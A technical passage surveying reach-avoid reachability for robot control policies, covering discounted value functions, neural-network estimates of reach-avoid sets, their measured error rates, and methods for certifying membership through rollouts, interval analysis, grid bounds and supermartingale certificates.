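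A member must now have a value strictly below 0. The parked robot's value is 0, because the discounted margins 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on approach 0 without becoming negative. A run that only touches the edge of a closed target also has value 0, so the sign does not distinguish it from the parked robot. Both this paper and Li, Gong and Herbert therefore use open target sets and treat the edge of the failure set as a failure.

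The discounted value can also be easier for a network to learn. In the one-dimensional example, the undiscounted value jumps at 0.5, from about −0.5 just inside the set to 1.5 outside it. Li, Lee and colleagues prove that their discounted value is Lipschitz continuous if γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1, which holds here when γ is below about 0.990. But discounting brings the value very close to 0 for members that take many steps to reach the target. With γ = 0.9, a start that needs 100 steps to reach a depth of 1 inside the target has a value of about −0.00003, so a tiny error in the learned value could reverse its sign.

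On a grid, a discount may not be necessary. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, prove that their calculation is also valid without a discount (γ = 1) if it starts from the correct function and runs until it converges. They tested it on a constant-speed car controlled only by steering, with a grid of about 1.7 million cells. The calculation took 2.69 seconds without a discount and 2.86 seconds with γ = 0.96, and the two runs classified the states similarly.

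In continuous time, the recursion becomes a variational inequality, a condition in which different equations apply in different regions. For a fixed policy, let V̇ be the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. Then

max{ min{ V̇, l − V }, g − V } = 0,

with V = max{l, g} at the deadline. Where V lies strictly between g and l, it stays constant along the trajectory, as it does for the drive policy at 0, 2 and 4. The version that Thorup and colleagues print has the opposite sign on the rate of change, apparently by mistake, since their payoff leads to the form above. Without a deadline there is no end condition, and the discount has to make the solution unique instead. Li, Gong and Herbert prove that it does so for their continuous-time version. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves uniqueness for a related value with a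 contraction factor of e^(−λσ), where λ is the discount rate and σ is the length of time that each update covers. Longer updates therefore reduce errors by more per round.

### What the size of the value means

If the undiscounted value is −v, the target margin reaches −v or lower at some step, and the failure margin has not been above −v up to then. If both margins are signed distances, the run gets at least v units inside the target and stays at least v units clear of failure until then. From position 0, the drive policy's value is −1. If an error shifted every position on this run forward by 0.9, the vehicle would finish at 6.9, still in the target. Hsu and colleagues tested a pursuit game and found, by searching more widely over the defender's moves, that the attacker could still win from 1.2% of the tested starts where it had lost the learned players' run. The average value there was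 −0.02, so the attacker barely succeeded.

The undiscounted value does not measure time to arrival. It is −1 at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, although the vehicle needs anywhere from zero to three steps to reach the target from them. It also does not measure distance to the edge of the set. Position 4.9 is well inside [−1, 7], but its value is only −0.1 because the vehicle lands at 6.9 and then leaves the target. A positive value does not distinguish a late arrival from a crash. With T = 3, the value is 1 both at −2, from which the vehicle arrives late, and at 8, from which it crashes. The value is not a probability either, so 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of success or failure.

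Changing the scale of a margin changes the value but not the exact set. If the target margin is 10 times larger, the value at 0 falls from −1 to −3, because the failure margin now determines it, and the value at −2 rises from 1 to 10. With the discount of Hsu and colleagues, the set can change too. The alternative target margin (x − 5)(x − 7) is 3 at position 4 and 15 at position 2. With γ = 0.9, the value at 4 becomes −0.6 and the value at 2 becomes 0.96, so position 2 is also excluded from the set. Designers who use this discount should therefore avoid target margins that grow steeply with distance.

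With the discount of Li, Lee and colleagues, Tabbara and colleagues use the size of the value to bound how long the system will take to reach the target. If the value is −v and the target margin is nowhere below −m, the system arrives within log(v/m)/log(γ) steps. For the drive policy from 0, with v = 0.729, m = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is exactly 3 steps. They also computed cautious estimates of the value for the steered car, which placed 983,988 cells in the set, and simulated one random start from each of these cells. Every run reached the target within its time bound.

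He et al. use the size of the value as a safety buffer, setting the threshold for the recovery policy at −0.05 rather than 0 to allow for learning errors. Their target margin is −0.05 at 0.476 metres from the goal, only 2.4 centimetres closer than the distance that counts as arrival. Their failure margin is not a distance, so −0.05 does not correspond to any clearance from an obstacle. The discount adds hardly any caution, because with margins between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.999999, it can raise the value by at most about 0.002 over 1,000 steps. Whether a buffer of 0.05 is large enough therefore depends almost entirely on the network's errors.

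## Estimating the set with a neural network

A program can compute V exactly if it can store a number for every state. The running robot's 12 joints alone have 24 positions and velocities, far too many for a grid. He et al. therefore trained a neural network, V̂, to approximate V, and use its sign to predict whether the running policy will succeed.

### Training on recorded runs

They froze the running policy and then recorded it in 200,000 simulated episodes, with obstacles distributed as in the hardest level of its training. The data include the next state for every recorded state except the last in each episode.

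For each recorded state s_t, the program computes a training target from the right-hand side of the discounted equation. Since γ is 0.999999, the target is very close to

max{ g(s_t), min{ l(s_t), V̂_old(o_{t+1}) } }.

o_{t+1} is the network's input at the next step, and V̂_old is the network from the previous round of training. Near a collision, g takes its softened values. The program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between V̂(o_t) and the target, averaged over the episode. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from its goal with no collision coming, so that l is 0.6 and g is −1. If the old network returns −0.4 for the next state, the target is almost exactly −0.4. If it returns 0.8, the target is 0.6.

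He and colleagues set the value after the last step to +∞, so the last state's target is the only one that never depends on the network's earlier output. For all other states, the outcome of the run reaches the target through the network's estimates for later states, which is called bootstrapping. An error at one state can therefore enter the targets of the states before it.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) try to stop such errors from building up over long horizons. They train backwards from the deadline in short time windows, with a separate network for each. They correct each network against simulated runs and freeze it before moving to an earlier window.

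With a fixed policy and no randomness, each state in a recorded run can be scored without bootstrapping, because the run contains all the margins needed. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses such scores to correct a learned value. It simulates the policy from sampled states and counts an error wherever the learned value has the wrong sign.

### What the network sees

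The policy receives 61 numbers and the value network only 19.

| Quantity | Running policy | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Angular velocity of the body | yes | yes |
| Position of the goal | yes | yes |
| 11 distances to obstacles | yes | yes |
| Linear velocity of the body | no | yes |
| Joint positions and velocities | yes | no |
| Foot contacts, previous action | yes | no |
| Tilt of the body, heading of the goal | yes | no |
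| Time left | yes | no |

He and colleagues left out the joint measurements because there are many of them and they matter less for reaching the goal. They wanted to avoid overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that don't apply to new situations. This choice is reasonable, but it means different states can get the same estimate. For example, a galloping robot can have the same body velocity when it is about to push off and when it is about to land. The network returns the same number for both states, even though the robot might clear an obstacle in one case and clip it in the other.

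When several states share an input, the output that minimises the squared error is the average of their training targets. Suppose a network for the vehicle on a line takes only the position as input, and the data consist of one three-step run of the drive policy from each of −2, 0, 2 and 4. All four runs pass through position 4. The run from −2 ends there, outside the target set, so its training target at 4 is 1. The other three runs continue to 6, so their training targets at 4 are −1. The average is −0.5, so the network predicts success at 4 even when no time is left.

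Bootstrapping then spreads the error. On the run from −2, the targets at 2, 0 and −2 all come from the estimate at 4, so each is −0.5. The network therefore places −2 in the reach-avoid set, although the only recorded run from there failed to arrive. Scoring that run directly would have given −2 its correct value of 1.

Direct scores also average to −0.5 at position 4, so they would not help there, and neither would more data of the same kind. The estimate also depends on how often each run was recorded. With seven copies of the run from −2, the average at 4 would be 0.4, and the network would predict failure there. The remedy is to add the missing input, as Feng, Sahin and colleagues do by giving their networks the time step.

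Fontanari and colleagues also train a network on recorded runs of one fixed policy, but their network outputs a probability. The training target is 1 for a state in the target set, 0 for a failed state, and the network's output at the next state otherwise. An average of these training targets is easier to interpret than an average of margins. If hidden differences made the vehicle succeed on three of four visits to a position, the network should learn 0.75, the success rate in the data. But the method sets no deadline for reaching the target set, since a timeout only ends the recording. It also assumes that every run would eventually reach the target set or fail, which is not true of a robot that stops partway and stays there.

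He and colleagues did not compare their network with one that received the full state, so the effect of the missing inputs is unknown. Nakamura and colleagues made a similar comparison for a simulated robot that only had to avoid collisions. They picked 250 starting states from which an exact controller could keep the robot safe. A controller learned from the full state succeeded from 246 of them, and one learned from images succeeded from 240. The difference was small, but images may preserve much more of the relevant information than 19 numbers do about a galloping robot.

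### The theorem is about the exact solution

The proof by Hsu and colleagues that discounting causes no false successes applies only to the exact discounted value. A trained network approximates that value, and its error can be negative. At position 7.1, for example, the vehicle has just missed its target and both exact values are 0.1, but a network error of −0.15 gives −0.05, a false success. The zero-sublevel set of a trained network is therefore not guaranteed to lie inside the true reach-avoid set, whatever the discount factor.

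For their upward-moving point, Hsu and colleagues found that the discounted sets always lay inside the true set when they stored the values on a grid. When they used a network, the sets were generally inside it but had some errors near the boundary.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that a network fitted to reachability data does not automatically inherit the properties of the exact solution. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that the approximation error "carries no preferred sign". They consider networks that must cover many obstacle layouts at once, where rare layouts can cause unsafe states to be classified as safe without any warning. The running robot's network must also cover many layouts, since it evaluates every layout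 from 11 distances.

Training can bias the network's errors towards caution. DeepReach, a widely used method from 2021, trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation at randomly chosen states and penalises violations in both directions equally. For problems in which the system only has to stay safe, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, replace this with a one-sided penalty and a small margin. They prove that the exact solution of their shifted equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe. But the trained network only approximates that solution, so again the proof does not apply to the network itself.

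### Measured error rates

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues measured how often their networks produced false successes, where the network predicts success but the simulated run fails, and false failures, which are the reverse.

| Task | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns quickly | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Moon lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game with two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

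The car drives at constant speed and has to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The car's true maximal set is known from geometry, but the rates in the table do not use it. Hsu and colleagues instead compared the sign of the network's output with the result of simulating the policy they derived from the same network. They had no exact solution for the lander because computing one with six state variables would have taken too much computing power.

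For the pursuit game, they simulated both cars' learned policies for 100 steps from about 11.4 million starts. The attacker may win such a run only because the defender played badly, so they took a sample of the starts from which the attacker had won and tried 59,049 sequences of defender moves from each. In 33% of the sampled starts, the defender could stop the attacker. The network's false-success rate would therefore probably be higher than 23.3% if measured against the best possible defender.

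Simulated runs of a fixed policy define its set, so they are the right reference for an estimate of that set. The 2021 rates therefore show how well each network predicted the outcomes of its own policy, although Hsu and colleagues trained the networks to estimate the maximal set. The paper by He and colleagues gives no such rates for their network. They evaluate it with maps of its output around obstacles and with the collision rate of the whole robot, which also depends on the recovery policy.

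A false-success rate is usually defined as the share of failing states that the network accepts. It is easy to misread as the share of accepted states that will fail, which is what an operator wants to know. With the rates for the car that turns quickly, about 6.5% of accepted states fail if half of all states are failures, and 38% fail if 90% of all states are failures. The same network can therefore be fairly reliable in an open field and quite unreliable among dense obstacles.

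### A margin on the output

To allow for learning errors, He and colleagues chose a threshold of −0.05. They also tested three other thresholds, with three training runs for each.

| Threshold | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 78.0% ± 2.1 | 5.0% ± 0.6 |
| −0.01 | 78.1% ± 3.4 | 5.8% ± 1.9 |
| −0.05 | 79.1% ± 4.4 | 5.7% ± 2.9 |
| −0.1 | 75.8% ± 2.0 | 4.3% ± 0.6 |

The differences are about as small as the variation between training runs. He and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to the choice of threshold, which is correct for this range. The results do not show that the network's errors are smaller than 0.1.

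A more likely explanation is that few outputs fall between −0.1 and 0, so moving the threshold within that range changes few decisions. The true value lies there only if the robot's closest approach to the goal is between 45 and 50 centimetres. Most successful runs probably end closer to the goal, with values far below −0.1. A run that ends in a collision has a value near 1. If the network returns −0.6 shortly before a collision, none of the four thresholds triggers a warning.

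A margin of 0.05 would be enough if the network's error were at most 0.05 in every state, because an output below −0.05 would then imply a negative value. But training reduces the average squared error over the recorded states, which does not guarantee a small error in each one. If the average squared error were 0.0025, a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the network could be exactly right in 99.9% of the recorded states and wrong by about 1.6 in the rest, more than 30 times the margin.

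A small average squared error limits how common large errors are. If the average is 0.0001, at most 4% of states can have an error of 0.05 or more. But this limit holds only if states occur as often as they did in the data, and the states with large errors may be the ones that matter most, such as those just before a collision. He and colleagues also tested the robot in more crowded conditions than they used to train the running policy. Training used up to eight obstacles in an area of 11 by 5 metres, while the tests used eight in 5.5 by 4 metres, which is 2.5 times the highest density in training. If the recorded episodes used the same area as the policy's training, crowded situations were much rarer in the network's data than in the tests.

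A larger margin would exclude more false successes, but also more true members. Choosing a large enough margin requires separate evidence about the errors, for example from new simulated runs.

### Newer estimates of the maximal set

Two more recent projects have measured the accuracy of learned values more thoroughly. Both estimate what the best possible control can achieve, so their accuracy results do not apply to the set of a fixed policy.

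Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, estimate the states from which a system can stay safe, with no target to reach. They add labels from model predictive control, a technique that simulates many sequences of actions and picks the best. The network learns both to match these labels and to satisfy the equation. A final training stage multiplies the penalty by a large factor wherever the network predicts safety but the label indicates failure.

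They tested the combination on a drone that moves only vertically, for which they could compute the true value on a grid. The mean squared error was 7.81 for a network trained on the equation alone, 0.41 for one trained only on about 10 million labels, and 0.009 for the combined method with about 10,000 labels. They warn that a network trained on the equation alone can be far from the true value even when its training loss looks low. The parked robot example is an extreme case, because its false values satisfy the undiscounted equation exactly.

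The next table shows how much of the state space each method could classify as safe after a statistical correction for the network's errors.

| System | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Racing car, 7 state variables | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |

The drone's true safe set covers 26.2% of the state space, so the combined method recovered most of it. Feng, Qiu and Bansal regard any learned set that hasn't been corrected as only a "candidate safe set".

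Labels of this kind are less reliable than those from recorded runs of a fixed policy. If the search finds actions that succeed in simulation, the state belongs to the maximal set of the simulated system. If the search fails, it may have missed a sequence that works. For a fixed policy, a single run shows whether the state belongs to that policy's set.

Thorup and colleagues extended the method to reach-avoid problems for their docking satellite. They chose the form of the network so that its output at the deadline equals the correct combination of the two margins for any parameter values. They lengthened the horizon in stages, checking the network against fresh labels before each extension. In the two-dimensional version of the task, which has six state variables, position and rotation do not affect each other, so the researchers could solve the two parts on separate grids and combine the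 results.

They then drew 500,000 states from a region around the reach-avoid tube and compared three networks with the grid solution.

| Method | Members accepted | Non-members accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 10.84% | 0.01% |
| 2021 method of Hsu and colleagues | 95.58% | 58.52% |
| Method with added labels | 81.12% | 0.15% |

The new network missed about a fifth of the set but accepted very few states outside it. The 2021 method accepted most states, whether inside or outside the set. Its false-success rate was much higher here than in any of the 2021 tests, but those tests compared the network with its own policy on easier tasks. Thorup and colleagues ran the 2021 method themselves, and it might have done better with more tuning.

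Thorup and colleagues note that the grid solution blurs sharp shapes such as the docking port, so some of the apparent errors may be errors of the grid. They combine the two grids by taking the larger of the two values, which may also introduce error. This accepts a state if the satellite can get its position and its orientation right by the deadline, even if it cannot get both right at the same moment. The effect is probably small, since a satellite that reaches the correct position early can nearly hold still.

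Because of the blurring, they judged the controllers by simulated docking attempts. With six state variables, the new controller docked in 99.6% of 500 attempts, compared with 99.8% for the grid controller. The 2021 method never docked, even with an additional safety filter. It timed out in 96% of attempts and collided in the rest. Any of these 500 starts that its network accepted would have been a false success for its own policy, even if the start belonged to the maximal set.

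The full problem has 13 state variables, so a grid with 51 points per variable would need about 10²² points. On this problem, the new controller docked in 98.88% of 10,000 attempts and collided in 0.58%, while the 2021 method again never docked in 500. These attempts started from states all over the state space, including some outside the learned tube, and the safety filter was active. They show that the controller works well but don't measure the network's false-success rate. Measuring that rate for the controller's own reach-avoid set would require recording the network's prediction at each starting state and comparing it with what the controller achieved within the 10-second horizon with the filter off.

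## Proving that states belong to the set

A network's output is only a prediction, so an operator who relies on it needs separate evidence that it is right. Proofs can cover a single state, the area around it, or a whole region, but they require more computation as the region or the number of state variables grows. Statistical tests require much less computation but only show what proportion of states belongs to the set.

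### One state

If nothing is random and the simulator computes the model exactly, one rollout of at most T steps shows whether a state belongs to the policy's set. A successful rollout proves that, in this model, the policy reaches the target from that state within T steps without failing first.

Hsu and colleagues also used rollouts to estimate the maximal set. They accepted a state if a simulated run of their learned policy succeeded from it. This test has no false successes "by construction", because a successful run shows that some control succeeds from that state. The test can still reject members of the set, because a failed run doesn't rule out other controls.

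With a disturbance or an opponent, a successful rollout no longer proves that its starting state belongs to the set, because it covers only one sequence of disturbances or opposing moves. For example, the drive policy succeeds from position 3 in an undisturbed rollout, but position 3 is outside the robust set.

A fast simulator could run a rollout before the robot commits to an action. But the rollout has to start from the robot's exact state, and sensors measure that state only approximately.

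### A neighbourhood

A rollout can also cover nearby starting states if trajectories that start close together stay close. If one step of the closed loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, then two runs that start a distance r apart are at most L^k · r apart after k steps.

Under the drive policy, L is 1 because every position moves by the same amount. The rollout from 2 reaches 6 after two steps, which is 1 unit inside the target, and stays at least 3 units below the failure limit until then. Every start within 1 unit of 2 therefore succeeds, so this rollout certifies [1, 3]. Rollouts from 0, 4 and 6 certify [−1, 1], [3, 5] and [5, 7], and together the four prove membership for the drive policy's entire set, [−1, 7]. A rollout from 1 would certify only position 1 itself, because it reaches the target only at its edges, 5 and 7.

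If distances between states can grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, a rollout that succeeds with a margin of 1 unit certifies only the states within 1/1.5² = 0.44 units of its starting state after 2 steps, and within 0.0003 units after 20. Covering a region with such small neighbourhoods quickly becomes impractical, since with 12 state variables, halving the radius multiplies the number of rollouts by about 4,000. For a running robot, there may be no useful bound on this growth, because two nearly identical states can lead to very different next states if a foot clips an obstacle in one and just misses it in the other.

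Li and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced the discount that keeps the set exact, use this idea in two certification methods that also allow for disturbances. Both begin with an undisturbed rollout of the learned policy and record its actions. They then bound how far the system could drift from this run if it repeated the same actions from a start up to ε_x away, with disturbances of size up to ε_d. After t steps the drift is at most

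Δ_t = L_x^t ε_x + (1 + L_x + … + L_x^(t−1)) L_d ε_d,

where L_x and L_d limit how strongly a change in the state or the disturbance affects the next state.

In the faster method, the Lipschitz constants of the two margins limit how much each margin can change over a distance of Δ_t. The neighbourhood passes if, even after the worst such change, the target margin is negative at some step and the failure margin is negative at that step and every earlier one. For the vehicle with disturbances of up to 0.5, L_x and L_d are both 1. The rollout from 4 is 1 unit inside the target after one step, and the disturbance can reduce that by 0.5, which leaves a radius of 0.5 around 4. From 2, two disturbances can reduce the margin to zero, so only the point 2 itself passes. If edges count as successes, this gives exactly the part of the robust set outside the target, which is the point 2 and the interval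 [3.5, 4.5].

For each step, the slower method builds a convex set (one without dents or holes) that contains every state the disturbed system could be in. It then finds the worst margin within that set by second-order cone programming, a type of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently. This can certify neighbourhoods that the faster method does not certify. For both methods, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon, and in the experiments both ran ten times per second.

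Neither method proves that the policy succeeds from the neighbouring states, because the bound assumes that the system repeats the recorded actions. Suppose a policy adds 2 everywhere except between 2.1 and 2.2, where a training error makes it add 0. The rollout from 2 never enters that interval, and repeating its actions would take the vehicle from 2.15 to 6.15. The certificate therefore correctly covers 2.15, since a successful control exists, but the policy would never move the vehicle from there.

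The certificate proves that the recorded actions succeed from every state in this neighbourhood, for any disturbances within the assumed limit. An operator can use this guarantee by making the system repeat those actions. To cover the policy instead, the bound must replace L_x with L_x + L_a L_π, where L_a limits the effect of the action on the next state and L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The faulty policy has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps, so this bound cannot certify it.

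Li and colleagues tested their methods on a two-drone race with 12 state variables. One drone starts behind and has to overtake the other and fly through a gate without entering the air that the other's propellers push down. The other drone's acceleration can vary unpredictably by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. They also simulated a car overtaking another on a highway with oncoming traffic. The table shows how often their policy and two policies from constrained reinforcement learning succeeded under random disturbances. The certified set in the table comes from the slower method.

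| Policy | Drone, learned set | Drone, certified set | Highway, learned set | Highway, certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 88.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 80.1% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 62.8% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 91.1% |

About one in nine starting states in the drone's learned set was a false success, and certification removed all of them. The drone policy's 100% success rates suggest that it also succeeds when it chooses its own actions instead of repeating recorded ones, though tests with random disturbances can't prove this. The other two policies sometimes failed from certified states. This can happen because certification only shows that some control succeeds.

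In a test with real drones, the overtaking drone succeeded from all 50 certified starts. Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries and to sunlight disturbing the motion-tracking cameras. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of the certificate, since the model includes neither batteries nor cameras, but it means the result does not measure the success rate of the complete system.

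### A whole region

A program can follow a whole box of starting states at once, instead of following one run and bounding the distance to its neighbours. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the program uses a simpler, larger set that contains it, called an outer approximation.

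If this larger set lies inside the target at some step, so does every state the system can actually reach at that step. If the larger sets up to that step also don't touch the failure set, no run has failed by then, and the whole box of starts belongs to the reach-avoid set. If the larger set extends outside the target, the check is inconclusive, because the part outside may contain no reachable states. Overestimating the states reached can therefore make the program reject starts that succeed, but not accept starts that fail. Together, the boxes that pass form an inner approximation of the reach-avoid set.

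Suppose the calculation widens the interval by 0.1 at each end in every step. Under the drive policy, the starts [1.2, 2.8] lead to [3.1, 4.9] and then to [5, 7], which fits inside the target. The starts [1, 3] lead to [2.9, 5.1] and then to [4.8, 7.2], so the program can't certify them as one box, although every one of them succeeds. The widening accumulates with each step. The whole box must also fit inside the target at a single step, so the program may have to split a large region into pieces.

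The program can also work backwards from the target, but with disturbances it then has to distinguish states that *may* reach a set from states that *must* reach it. If disturbances of up to 0.5 act on the drive policy, a vehicle at 7 moves to somewhere between 8.5 and 9.5, so it may or may not fail in that step. A program therefore has to include 7 when it works backwards from the failure set. It also has to leave out 4.8 when it works backwards from the target, because a vehicle there may overshoot. A sound proof needs an outer approximation of the states that may fail and an inner approximation of the states that must reach the target.

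*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) proposed combining the two directions for systems controlled by a neural network. It defines only the states that must reach a set and uses this definition for failures too, so by its wording a vehicle at 7 would pass the safety check for the next step. The calculation probably still gives the right states, because it lets the disturbance take any allowed value. Their March paper, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), corrected the definition and contains the first benchmarks.

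Going backwards through a neural network is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. The FaBRIC method writes the network and bounds on the dynamics as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which units of the network are switched on. For each state variable, a solver finds the lowest and highest values from which the next state can still be in the target. These limits form an outer box, and the method can repeat the calculation inside this box to shrink it.

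The program then searches the outer box for a smaller one from which every state must reach the target. The most successful search tests sample points, keeps those whose possible next states all lie in the target, and fits a large box between them. Sampling can miss states that may not reach the target, so the program propagates the whole candidate box forwards and certifies it only if the result lies inside the target.

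To verify a task with T steps, FaBRIC computes sets forwards from the initial states for most of the steps and backwards from the target for the rest. If the forward set lies inside the backward set where the two meet, all the initial states reach the target. FaBRIC rules out failure separately, by showing that the forward sets never overlap the failure set and that, at the meeting point, they don't overlap the states that may still fail. The next table gives computing times in seconds for the largest network in each benchmark. The last column adds the times for the target and failure checks so that the total can be compared with forward analysis alone, which does both in one run.

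| System | Steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 20 | 3.3 | 25.6 |
| Car, 4 state variables | 50 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft attitude, 6 state variables | 10 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

The combined method was almost four times as fast for the car but took twice as long for the aircraft. For the cart, the backward steps took far more time than they saved. The best choice therefore depends on the system, and Akinwande and colleagues leave the choice of the meeting point to future work. Even the faster method took two hours to verify ten steps of a system with six state variables.

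The proof shows that, from every state in the box, the policy reaches the target within T steps and does not fail at any step up to T, for all disturbances within their limits. This is the robust form of reading (c). The proof requires equations for the dynamics and a particular type of network that receives the full state. He and colleagues' robot meets neither requirement, since its model is a physics simulator and its policy receives only an observation.

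Grid methods can also prove membership for whole regions, but an ordinary grid solution is not a proof because standard solvers don't account for the error from replacing a continuous space with grid points. The computed set may therefore be too large or too small. Tabbara and colleagues instead compute an upper and a lower bound on the value in each cell. Under the sign convention of the vehicle example, the whole cell belongs to the set if the upper bound is zero or negative, and lies outside it if the lower bound is positive. Otherwise, the program splits the cell and tries again.

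The program evaluates each margin at the centre of the cell and uses the margin's Lipschitz constant to bound it in the rest of the cell. It also lists all the cells that the system could enter next. It computes the upper bound by assuming that the system enters the worst of these cells, and the lower bound by assuming that the system enters the best.

For example, suppose the line is divided into cells 1 unit wide, each including its left edge but not its right. The drive policy moves [3.5, 4.5) onto [5.5, 6.5), where l is at most −0.5, so every start in [3.5, 4.5) succeeds. It moves [4.5, 5.5) onto [6.5, 7.5). The bounds allow l to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 in both of these cells, so the result is unclear. After the program halves both cells, [4.5, 5) moves onto [6.5, 7), where l is at most 0, and [5, 5.5) is already in the target, so every start in [4.5, 5.5) succeeds.

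With a discount factor below 1, the bounds are valid after every round of the calculation, so the user can stop it at any time. Tabbara and colleagues bound the value of the best control, and their proof that a cell lies outside the set requires a finite number of possible actions. The same method works for a fixed policy if the closed loop is Lipschitz continuous and is treated as a system with only one possible action. The size of the grid again limits the method, and their examples have at most five state variables.

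### A certificate function

A proof need not follow the system step by step if a suitable function rules out failure. For random disturbances, Žikelić and colleagues use a reach-avoid supermartingale, a continuous function C that assigns a number to each state and meets four conditions:

- C is never negative.
- C is at most 1 in every initial state.
- C is at least 1/(1 − p) in every failure state.
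- Outside the target, wherever C is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value after one step is lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

With p = 0.8, C must be at least 5 in every failure state. Suppose C is 1 at a starting state, 0 in the target and 5 in a failure state, and the next step leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to the failure state with probability 0.1. The expected value of C after the step is 0.5, so C falls by 0.5 on average and the last condition holds at this starting state. If the probability of failure were 0.3, the expected value would be 1.5, and the condition would not hold.

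The proof uses the fact that a quantity that is never negative and never increases on average has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching five times its initial value, just as a gambler who enters a fair game with 1 dollar has at most a 20% chance of ever having 5. The probability that the system fails before it arrives is therefore at most 0.2. The system also can't go on forever without either arriving or reaching C = 5, because C would keep falling by ε per step on average and eventually become negative. The probability of arriving safely is therefore at least 0.8. If there are failure states, the method can't prove a probability of exactly 1, because 1/(1 − p) is then undefined.

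The certificate proves that, if the disturbances follow the assumed distribution, then from every initial state the closed loop reaches the target without failing first with probability at least p. This guarantee has no time limit, but we can derive one from ε. C starts at 1 or below and falls by at least ε per step on average, so the expected number of steps until the system reaches the target or C reaches its limit is at most 1/ε. The probability that this takes more than T steps is at most 1/(εT), so the system reaches the target safely within T steps with probability at least p − 1/(εT), which is 0.7 for p = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and T = 100.

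Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network as C and then verify it on a grid. To cover the states between grid points, the program checks at each point that C falls by more than τK, where τ is the spacing of the grid and

K = L_C (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_C, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of C, the dynamics and the policy, respectively. Moving the starting state by τ changes the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and K is used to convert the changes in both states into a change in C. Because the formula includes L_π, the proof applies to the policy's own actions. If the check fails at some point, the program adds that point to the training data and retrains the network.

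Tests of the method covered three small tasks, with a limit of three hours each. When the program could adjust the policy and the certificate together, it proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles. A simpler approach, which first finds a certificate for arrival and then derives a safety bound from it, proved only 47.9% for the pendulum and failed on the obstacle task.

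The results for fixed policies were worse. In another experiment, three policies were trained only briefly and then kept fixed, and the program found no certificate for any of them. The policies may have been too poor for a certificate to exist, or the search may have missed a valid one, so a failed search is not evidence that the states lie outside the set.

Other authors have proposed different conditions for certificates. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five sets of conditions for tasks without a deadline. The most restrictive set uses one function for safety and another for arrival. It can succeed only if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever, so it cannot be used for the drive policy, which never stops.

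The conditions of Žikelić and colleagues, and a related version in which C shrinks by a factor instead of a fixed amount, do not require permanent safety. But they assume a region that the system never leaves under any disturbance, and such a region may be hard to find or may not exist. If the system can leave the region, it can enter states where C is undefined. Cao and colleagues point out that the proof works without this assumption if C is also required to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the region.

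The remaining two sets of conditions avoid both restrictions. One uses a function h that is at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in failure states. Everywhere else, h must be at most λ times its expected value at the next step, for some λ just below 1. If h is also bounded, h(s) is a lower bound on the probability of success from s. For the undisturbed drive policy with λ = 0.99, h can be 0.99 at position 4 and 0.99² ≈ 0.98 at position 2, although the true probability is 1 at both. A λ closer to 1 gives a better bound. For a single starting state, Cao and colleagues report that a suitable h and λ exist for every p strictly below the true probability, but it is unknown whether this extends to all sets of starting states.

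A program may still fail to find a certificate that exists, because it searches only among functions of a certain form. In an example with two state variables, the search for polynomial certificates with the λ condition proved a probability of 0.15 with degree 8, 0.50 with degree 10 and 0.65 with degree 16, each in less than 20 seconds. The conditions that require permanent safety failed in all three cases. Small neural networks produced no valid certificate for this example, but this is weak evidence against them because the program stopped after 10 rounds of training. The polynomial method also requires polynomial dynamics, which a closed loop with an ordinary neural network doesn't have.

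### A proportion of states

Engineers often test complicated systems by running many rollouts and looking for failures. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification and consider it weaker than verification, because finding no failure does not prove that there is none. But if the starting states are drawn independently at random, the results give a bound on the proportion of starting states that lead to failure.

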